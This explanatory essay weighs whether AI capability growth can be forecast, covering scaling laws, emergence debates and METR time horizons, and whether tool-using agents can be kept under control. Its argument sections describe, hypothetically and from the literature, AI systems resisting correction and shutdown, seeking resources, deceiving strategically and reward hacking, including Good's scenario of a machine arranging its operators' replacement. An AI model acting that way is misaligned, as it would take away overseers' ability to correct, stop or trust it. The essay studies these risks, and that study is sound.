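# Is growth in AI capability predictable, and can tool-using AI systems be kept under control?

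## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much more capable over the past decade, and developers increasingly connect them to tools such as web browsers, code interpreters and email accounts. A common argument is that capability will keep rising along a curve researchers have already traced, and that highly capable systems with tools and outside resources will become hard to control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that need assessment.

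Capability is what a system can do when it tries, regardless of what it usually does or what its operators allow. Control is the ability of the people responsible for a system to limit, correct or stop what it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear path to regaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines the term more broadly. It takes being in control to mean being able to set goals and reliably reach them, so people can lose some control to systems far below superhuman ability. The narrower sense fits the argument better because the argument concerns what people can do about a particular system.

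### What the systems are

A language model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Training software adjusts the strengths of the connections, called "weights", until the outputs improve, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, describes building a model as a series of stages. In pretraining, developers run the network through an enormous collection of text and other material, and after each wrong guess the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right one more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

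After pretraining has taught a model to continue existing text, reinforcement learning teaches it to produce answers that score well. A human rater or an automatic check, such as a test of whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right, scores each answer, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score only roughly captures what the developer wanted, the model may learn to earn high scores in ways the developer didn't intend.

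Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a trained model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred mathematics problems, each marked right or wrong. Most published curves of AI progress plot benchmark results or indices built from them.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, describes it as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds the model's input, calls the tools and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to next week. The harness passes the model the request and a list of the available tools, a calendar and an email account. The model's first output is a short line of structured text containing the calendar tool's name and a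 query for next week's free slots. The harness, which is ordinary software, recognises the line, queries the calendar, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. The next output names the email tool and contains a message to the surgery proposing Tuesday at ten. The harness sends the message, appends the surgery's reply when it arrives and runs the model again. The loop ends when an output calls no tool.

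The model in this example only produces text. Everything that happens in the calendar or at the surgery happens because the harness acts on that text, and no person has to look at the steps in between.

### The argument in numbered steps

With those pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI capability will keep rising, along a curve already known from past measurements.
2. Tools turn that capability into effects in the world.
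3. A sufficiently capable system may pursue ends that its developers and users did not intend, and may resist correction.
4. People's means of limiting, correcting and stopping such systems will not improve as fast as the systems do.
5. Therefore, highly capable systems with tools will become hard to control.

Short statements of the argument usually leave out premise 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Someone could accept the first three premises and still hold that monitoring, security and testing will keep up with AI capability. Aircraft, for example, have become far more powerful since 1910 but no harder to control, because the means of controlling them improved too.

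Premise 1 claims both that capability will rise and that it will rise along a known curve. Capability could rise without following that curve. Bengio and colleagues find current trends consistent with continued improvement up to 2030, but they consider a slowdown, a continuation of recent rates and a dramatic acceleration all plausible.

Premise 2 assumes that someone will give AI systems access to tools. This is probably the easiest assumption to accept, because an assistant that can send an email is worth more than one that can only draft it.

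Premise 3 concerns misalignment, the pursuit of objectives other than the intended ones. Uuk and colleagues treat alignment with the developer's aims as sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safeguards could still let people control a misaligned system. The part about resisting correction rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give a capable agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

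The conclusion can also be more or less severe. Uuk and colleagues cite a scheme by Stix and colleagues that grades loss of control by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. It runs from "deviation", where both are low, through "bounded" loss, which is severe but can be stopped, to "strict" loss, which is severe and persistent. "Loss of control" can therefore mean an agent that deletes the wrong folder or one that nobody can switch off, and evidence for the milder case is not necessarily evidence for the more serious one. Control can also be lost passively, without a misaligned system, if people delegate more and more decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for them to oversee. The five steps above describe the active route, in which a system works against the people overseeing it.

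### From Good to today's agents

The worry that machines could take control from people dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by lukeprog (2012), the pen name of Luke Muehlhauser, quotes him. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though usually dated to 1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good also thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He expected it to be the last invention people need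 make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

By 1970 Good doubted that an off switch would be enough to keep a machine under control. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he imagined a machine that recommends who should operate it, advises paying them well, and later replaces them with robots. Each step depends on human decisions, and the machine needs only a way to give advice.

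Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave Good's reasoning the form of a philosophical argument, though his quotation of Good stops before the condition about docility. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will soon be AI++. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a lack of will or a deliberate ban. Chalmers also recorded the dates earlier writers had predicted, including Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Good's missed date doesn't refute the argument that capability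 will grow, but it does count against the idea that anyone then knew how fast it would grow.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) shifted the emphasis from how such a system would arise to what it would do. Bostrom argued that a system with a harmless final goal, such as proving a mathematical conjecture, could still have reason to acquire resources and prevent its own shutdown. He also argued that specifying a safe goal is harder than it looks.

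Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, then put the case as six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, that plan, and that model the world well enough to predict what power would let them do; (2) there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power with very damaging results; (5) this will scale to the permanent disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, so their probabilities multiply, and the conclusion can be unlikely even if each premise is fairly likely. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5 percent, and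 raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He did not think the argument required a sudden leap in capability. The five-step argument above claims much less than his, since control can become hard without humanity losing it permanently.

Carlsmith was reasoning about systems that did not yet exist. Now that agents are in use, researchers have begun to test premises like his directly. Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence from 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 on eight properties that would enable active loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Most properties received the same rating, but the evidence on autonomous replication conflicted, and the evidence on situational awareness leaned against systems having it. No study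 generalised well from the laboratory to ordinary use.

### Smooth, predictable, fast, unbounded

People debating premise 1 often confuse four properties of a growth curve. Growth is smooth if it has no large jumps between successive systems. It is predictable if someone could have forecast it from earlier data with useful accuracy. It is fast if it outpaces the people who have to respond to it, so whether growth is fast depends on those people as well as on the machines. It is unbounded if it has no ceiling. A curve can have some of these properties and lack others, as some invented capability scores show.

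| Series | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 24 | 30 | 37 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 25 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 |

Series A and B are both smooth, and they are identical up to year 4. A forecaster who has only the scores up to that point cannot tell whether the yearly gain will keep growing, as in A, or start shrinking, as in B, so a smooth series can still be unpredictable. Series D jumps, but if a new machine arrives every three years on a published schedule, forecasters can expect the jumps.

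A predictable trend gives people more time to prepare only if they act on the forecast before they see anything alarming. Series C, for example, multiplies by four every year, so anyone could extend it. Suppose that a score of 1,000, which the series passes in year 6, requires a safeguard that takes three years to build. A government that waits until the score reaches 64, in year 4, will finish in year 7, a year too late. One that extrapolates in year 2 and starts at once will finish in year 5, a year early.

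On unbounded growth, Chalmers quotes a calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the designers are programs running on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers distinguishes this "speed explosion" from Good's intelligence explosion, because either could occur without the other. He grants that the laws of physics rule out the infinite version, but sees little reason to think human thought is anywhere near the physical limit.

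The argument does not need all four properties. A ceiling on capability undermines it only if the ceiling is below the level at which control becomes hard. If growth is unpredictable, the words "already known" in premise 1 are false, but control is no easier, because a rise that nobody can forecast is, if anything, harder to prepare for. Speed matters mainly to premise 4.

### Three curve shapes, and how to read the charts

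An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor over equal intervals of time. Series C is exponential, with a doubling time of six months. The formula is y = a × 2^(t/d), where a is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time.

In a power law, y = a × x^b, multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the computation used for training cuts a model's error by a fifth. The error then falls from 100 to 80, to 64, to about 51 as computation rises a thousandfold. If developers increase computation tenfold every two years, the error will also fall by a fifth every two years, and it will seem to depend on time. This progress will stop when computation stops growing, even though the power law still holds.

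An S-shaped curve starts out like an exponential, is steepest in the middle and flattens towards a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is k × (1 − y/L), where L is the ceiling and k the growth rate at the start. At 5 percent of the ceiling, this rate is only 5 percent lower than that of a true exponential, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. Early data are therefore of very little use for estimating the ceiling. Benchmark scores have a ceiling of 100 percent, so a flattening score may mean only that the test has no hard questions left.

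Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential becomes a straight line on such a chart, and its slope gives the doubling time. An S-shaped curve starts straight and then flattens. A power law is straight only if the horizontal axis is logarithmic too. The scale also makes errors look smaller. On an axis from 1 to 10,000, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is off by less than a twelfth of the chart's height.

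### Three lines of reply

Critics of the argument make three main objections. Some point out that AI systems have no bodies and so depend on people for anything physical, which challenges premise 2, that tools turn capability into effects in the world. Others reply that a system can act only through the accounts, networks and instruments that people open to it, which challenges both premise 2 and premise 4, that the means of control will fall behind. A third group challenges premise 1, citing evidence that systems often accomplish less in real work than their test scores suggest, so the trend in test scores may not match the trend in the capability that matters.

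## How well does the size of a training run predict what a model can do?

The best candidate for the "known curve" in premise 1 is a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error, called its loss, to the model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 4.61 if it was 1 percent. Scaling laws predict the average loss over a large body of text.

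Scaling laws predict a model's loss well, but they are much worse at predicting whether it will be able to do a particular task, which is what most people want to know.

### Scaling laws for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the amount of computation, as long as the other two were not limiting the model. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The exponent for computation was about 0.05, so using ten times as much cut the loss by about 11%. These trends held over more than six powers of ten, and the depth and width of the network made little difference.

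Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers then built increasingly large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues using the same schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments in every run, whatever its length. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

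To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The 2020 power law had worked well for models trained in one particular way, but a better way of training gave more capability for the same computation.

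Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from seeing only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

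Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N), so N^0.34 is about 4,870 and the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), so D^0.28 is about 2,520 and the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. If N and D were both ten times larger, the size term would shrink by a factor of 10^0.34, about 2.19, to 0.038. The data term would shrink by a factor of 10^0.28, about 1.91, to 0.086, and the loss would fall to about 1.81. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation.

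It is hard to say whether that improvement is large or small. The loss has fallen by 6 percent, and the typical probability that the model gives to the right token has risen from about 14 percent to about 16 percent, but the gap between the model's loss and the floor has halved. The formula has no term for any ability, so it can't be used to tell which description is closer to what a user would notice.

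The formula's constants turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which matched the points much better than the original constants. The 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting software had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

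| Constants | Loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at ten times both | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The two sets of constants come from the same experiments and nearly agree on Chinchilla, but they disagree more about the larger model. The original constants give it a loss of 1.81, which is about the re-fit's floor, the loss that no model of any size could beat. That floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the exact figures aren't very reliable either. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines biases in a popular shortcut from the 2022 paper. The shortcut fits a parabola to the losses of models trained with equal compute and takes the lowest point as the best model size.

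OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss before the model was finished, which is harder than fitting a curve to finished models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at its partial results, and it was very close to GPT-4's actual final loss on a body of the company's own code.

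OpenAI also forecast a measure closer to a skill, the share of GPT-4's attempts at short programming problems that would pass automatic tests. It based the forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for one group was very accurate, and the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

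This is probably the best public evidence that a developer can foresee a model's performance, but it covers a narrow range. The method works only on problems that small models sometimes solve, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. The report also describes a reasoning task, Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models got worse as they grew, a trend that GPT-4 reversed. OpenAI kept the model's size and training computation secret, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise.

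### Why a lower loss does not settle a task score

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can barely change when a model learns a skill that affects only a few tokens. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a multiplication, and a model learns to multiply, so that the probability it gives the right answer rises from 1 percent to 90 percent. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045, which is less than a twentieth of the improvement in the Chinchilla example.

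Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested a standard method for predicting task scores, which assumes that a score is an S-shaped function of average loss. They gave the method the true loss from later in the training run, so it didn't have to forecast it. Its predictions were still off by 3.56 percentage points on average over 66 tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, its average error was 3.6 points, only slightly better than the 3.9 points from guessing the average score of other models. The models were fairly small, though, with at most 12 billion parameters, and many of them probably scored close to chance on MMLU.

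Loss is also a weak predictor of how different models rank on hard tests. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families by their performance on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge, and then by their loss on ordinary web text. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation.

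Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers, so a forecaster has to predict those as well as the probability of the right one. Suppose the right answer to a question is A. A small model gives A a probability of 2 percent and B 1 percent, with nearly all the rest on tokens that are not among the options. A larger model gives A 4 percent and B 5 percent. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, 3.22 instead of 3.91, but it picks B and gets the question wrong.

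Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that the scoring method has a large effect on how closely test results follow training computation. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and calculated the correlation between score and computation for each question. On a test of school science, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. That share fell to about 40 percent when they compared this probability only with those of the other options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

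### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes tasks on which small models score near chance and larger ones score well above it, with little sign of improvement at sizes in between. It calls these abilities emergent. If such jumps are real and common, premise 1 is doubtful, because a forecaster who has only the small models' scores has no trend to extrapolate.

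Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models. A metric that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make steady improvement look like a leap. Testing on too few examples adds to the effect, because a low success rate then shows up as zero.

If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and has the same independent chance p of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is p^20.

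| Accuracy per step | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.08% | 1.2% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

In 100 attempts at the task, a model with 70 percent accuracy on each step would most likely never succeed. At 80 percent it would succeed about once, and at 99 percent about 82 times. A researcher who scored the individual steps would have seen a gradual rise throughout.

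This explains a good deal, and it gives forecasters useful advice: measure the steps. But it changes nothing for the person who needs the task done. If an agent is moving a company's records to a new system and one mistake ruins the result, an accuracy of 95 percent per step still means failure nearly two times out of three. The same arithmetic applies to harmful tasks. An attack on a computer network with 20 necessary steps goes from usually failing to usually succeeding as accuracy per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, and the danger thresholds that developers set for their models concern the whole attack. (An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better than p^20, so the climb may begin earlier than the table suggests.)

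Forecasting a model's success rate on each step and then calculating its success rate on the whole task can also be unreliable, because small errors compound. If a forecaster expects a model to succeed at each step 97 percent of the time and the actual rate is 99 percent, the forecast for a 20-step task is 54 percent and the actual rate is 82 percent. For a 200-step task, the forecast is 0.2 percent and the actual rate is 13 percent. Many real tasks also don't divide neatly into steps that anyone can mark separately.

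A finer metric does not always restore the smooth curve. In their later study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which accounts for the model's confidence in each option. The relation between score and computation stayed almost as weak as it had been after the comparison with the wrong options. They also cite a claim by Du and colleagues (2024) that task performance becomes predictable only after loss falls below a certain threshold. If that is right, performance on some tasks has a flat stretch even when researchers plot it against loss instead of size.

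Another possibility, proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is that models learn many separate skills abruptly while their average error falls smoothly. Suppose that predicting text requires many skills, and that the k-th most common is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model learns each skill all at once, starting with the most common. After it has learned n skills, its remaining error comes from the ones it lacks. The sum of their frequencies is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, which is a power law in n. With α = 0.3, learning ten times as many skills halves the remaining error. Each new skill reduces the total error so little that the overall curve looks smooth, even though the curve for any single skill is a step.

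On this account, the jumps are real, and no change of metric would remove them. But smooth loss curves can't confirm this, because a model that learned every skill gradually would produce them too. Hu and colleagues point out that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on still others, even where the average over many tasks is smooth.

The dispute over emergence has a more mixed outcome than either side's title suggests. Some jumps result from how tests are scored, and researchers can predict them, but only if they know in advance which skill to measure and have a test that detects small amounts of it.

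### How good are forecasts of task scores?

Several groups have tried to find formulas that predict task scores directly from training, and the results depend heavily on which scores they chose. According to Patel and colleagues, Lourie and colleagues (2025) found that only a minority of these formulas extrapolated reliably. That is a poor record for a method on which premise 1 partly depends.

Average scores across many tests are more predictable than scores on single tests. To avoid the expense of training new models, Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the published scores of existing ones. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors can summarize many scores, and the researchers related those factors to training computation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, relies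 on the same correlation between tests. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, repeated this kind of analysis and found that three factors accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in scores, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining computation.

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied the best performance developers can achieve with a given amount of pretraining. Typical performance varies a lot for the same amount, because developers modify models differently afterward. The researchers therefore collected scores for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks, and for each benchmark drew an S-shaped boundary that 98 percent of the models should fall below. For models pretrained with 10^24 arithmetic operations, the boundary was 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent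 on hard mathematics problems.

On four of the six benchmarks, a boundary drawn from one period's models still fit the next period's. The share of new models below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On mathematics, the boundary kept moving up.

This is a weaker test of prediction than it may appear. Each new period lasted only three months, and the researchers compared old and new models only within the range of computation that both covered, so they tested whether the relation was stable, not whether it extended to larger models. A line that ignored computation also did fairly well. Its share of models was off by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped boundary.

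Zhang and colleagues estimated how the best attainable score for a model of 13 billion parameters changed over a longer period, from the earliest to the latest date in their data. It rose from 3 percent to 94 percent on the mathematics test and from 15 percent to 52 percent on a harder version of MMLU. The estimate holds the number of parameters fixed but not the amount of training, so some of the gain may come from longer runs. Even so, a forecaster at the earlier date could not have predicted the later scores from the number of parameters alone.

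Researchers can make better forecasts when they use more information than loss or computation. Patel and colleagues gave each model a worked solution, written by a strong AI system, and recorded how well the model predicted each successive token. A model that fails to solve a problem on its own may still assign the crucial step a high probability after reading the steps before it. The researchers used these records to build a score that ranked their 18 models with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. The same approach roughly halved the error in forecasts of a model's accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in computation.

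Combining the measurements, though, required the models' real scores on other tests, and a ranking doesn't predict how capable the best model will be. The method also requires solutions to the problems for comparison, and none exist for the abilities that worry people most, such as doing research that nobody has done yet.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with the problem of small models that score zero. They made each test easier in stages by showing the model part of a correct solution. With enough help even weak models began to succeed, and accuracy rose smoothly both with the amount of help and with the size of the model. The researchers fitted a single formula to both and then set the help to zero to forecast how larger models would do on the original test.

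This method cut the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several families of models and three tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The most detailed case used a variant in which a stronger model that had been given the solution influenced the choice of each token. Training runs of at most 10^20 operations were used to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many. The larger model scored 25.9 percent on school mathematics problems. The forecast was within 3 points of that score, while a conventional formula fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low.

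This is an advance on the claim that nobody can forecast an ability before it appears. It also gives some idea of how inaccurate the usual method was, since an error of 21 points is enough to make a model that can barely do something look like one that does it routinely. Like the worked solutions of Patel and colleagues, the new method requires someone to know the answers first.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

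The Hoffmann formula describes pretraining, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. Neither N nor D captures these, so two systems built on the same pretrained model can differ greatly in capability.

The size of a training run predicts some abilities better than others. Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained models with the best versions developers had made using similar amounts of computation. The pretrained models were already close to the best on knowledge-heavy tests but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast based on pretraining alone would therefore be reasonable for factual knowledge but much too low for mathematics.

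Reinforcement learning also makes results depend on thresholds. A model that never solves a certain kind of problem earns no reward to learn from. If slightly more pretraining raises its success rate from zero to 1 percent, reinforcement learning can reward those successes, and the final gain may be far larger than one would expect from so little extra pretraining. Scaling laws also don't predict which tasks developers will choose to train on, which depends on what they can score automatically and what they can sell.

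Performance is somewhat predictable within a single training method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) found that performance followed an S-shaped curve as computation on reinforcement learning grew, and that for stable methods, results from early in a run predicted later performance. Different methods had different performance ceilings. A developer who has settled on a method can therefore plan a large run with some confidence, but outsiders can't forecast the field three years ahead this way, because by then developers will be using methods whose ceilings nobody has measured.

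Computation at the time of use makes prediction difficult in a more basic way, because a trained model no longer has a single level of performance. The simplest way to use more computation is to have the model try again. If it solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts will include at least one success about 92 percent of the time. The system's success rate stays at 5 percent, however, unless the user can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a program to see if it works.

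How quickly models seem to improve with more pretraining also depends on how many attempts the tester allows per problem, which can be chosen after training. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a power law with a floor to minus the logarithm of the pass rate, which is zero when every problem is solved. As the number of attempts grows, the exponent for pretraining computation rises from about 0.12 to about 0.375. Ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the part above the floor at the lower exponent, and more than half at the higher one.

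Agents can also use extra computation to run their work, read the results and revise it over hours. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten recent models on 71 research and engineering tasks. They fitted S-shaped curves to each model's early progress and used them to predict its later average scores. For one set of tasks, they used the first 60 percent of the allowed time to predict the rest, and for the other, the first eight hours to predict hours ten and twelve. The typical error was 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.1 from assuming that scores would stop rising, so the curves helped only a little.

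A model's early score was a poor guide to its later progress. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at about the same level and then diverged. Averaged over the kinds of task, the mean score rose from 38 to 45 as models were given more time, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83 percent in the first interval to 48 percent in the last. Which models kept improving depended on the kind of task.

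Zheng and colleagues made these forecasts from each model's early progress and its scores on 29 other benchmarks, without using the size of the training run.

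## What do measurements of AI progress since 2019 show?

Forecasters can also leave training aside and plot what models can do against their release dates. Doing this over several years requires a benchmark that stays useful, but most AI benchmarks quickly become saturated, meaning they no longer separate a good model from a better one. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how this happened to MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4 percent. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent. They can't legitimately score much higher, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

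Scores on its harder replacements are rising too. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that during 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to about 25 percent. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, rose from about 10 to about 25 percent. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed, in *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98 percent on a revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

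Scores on one test also help little in predicting scores on the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone in 2013 who could have extended the curve for speech recognition to 2015 but had no way of knowing that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Two research groups, METR and Epoch AI, have therefore built scales meant to outlast any single test.

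### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them.

METR assembled tasks of very different difficulty and timed programmers it hired to do them. According to Second Thoughts, 66 of the tasks take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest come from a set on which experts can make progress if they have a full eight hours. One task Lee describes, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, took about eight hours.

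The researchers then ran each model on the same tasks and recorded how often it succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the group posts its results, describes the last step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The horizontal axis shows task length on a logarithmic scale, and the curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

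where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80 percent.

Both horizons refer to how long tasks take people. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours, and it will fail at about half of such tasks.

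Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how different the two readings can be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50 percent horizon on the original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80 percent horizon as 27 minutes. From these two points, k = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58, and the formula then gives the rest of the curve.

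| Time a person needs | 7 seconds | 1 minute | 27 minutes | 1 hour | 4 h 49 min | 8 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 99% | 96% | 80% | 71% | 50% | 43% | 22% |

On this curve the model is 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. The two ends of the table are extrapolations and shouldn't be taken too literally, but the important point is that reliability falls slowly as tasks get longer. A 43 percent chance of finishing a day's work is very useful to someone who can check the result and try again, but even the 27-minute tasks go wrong one time in five, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the result unchecked.

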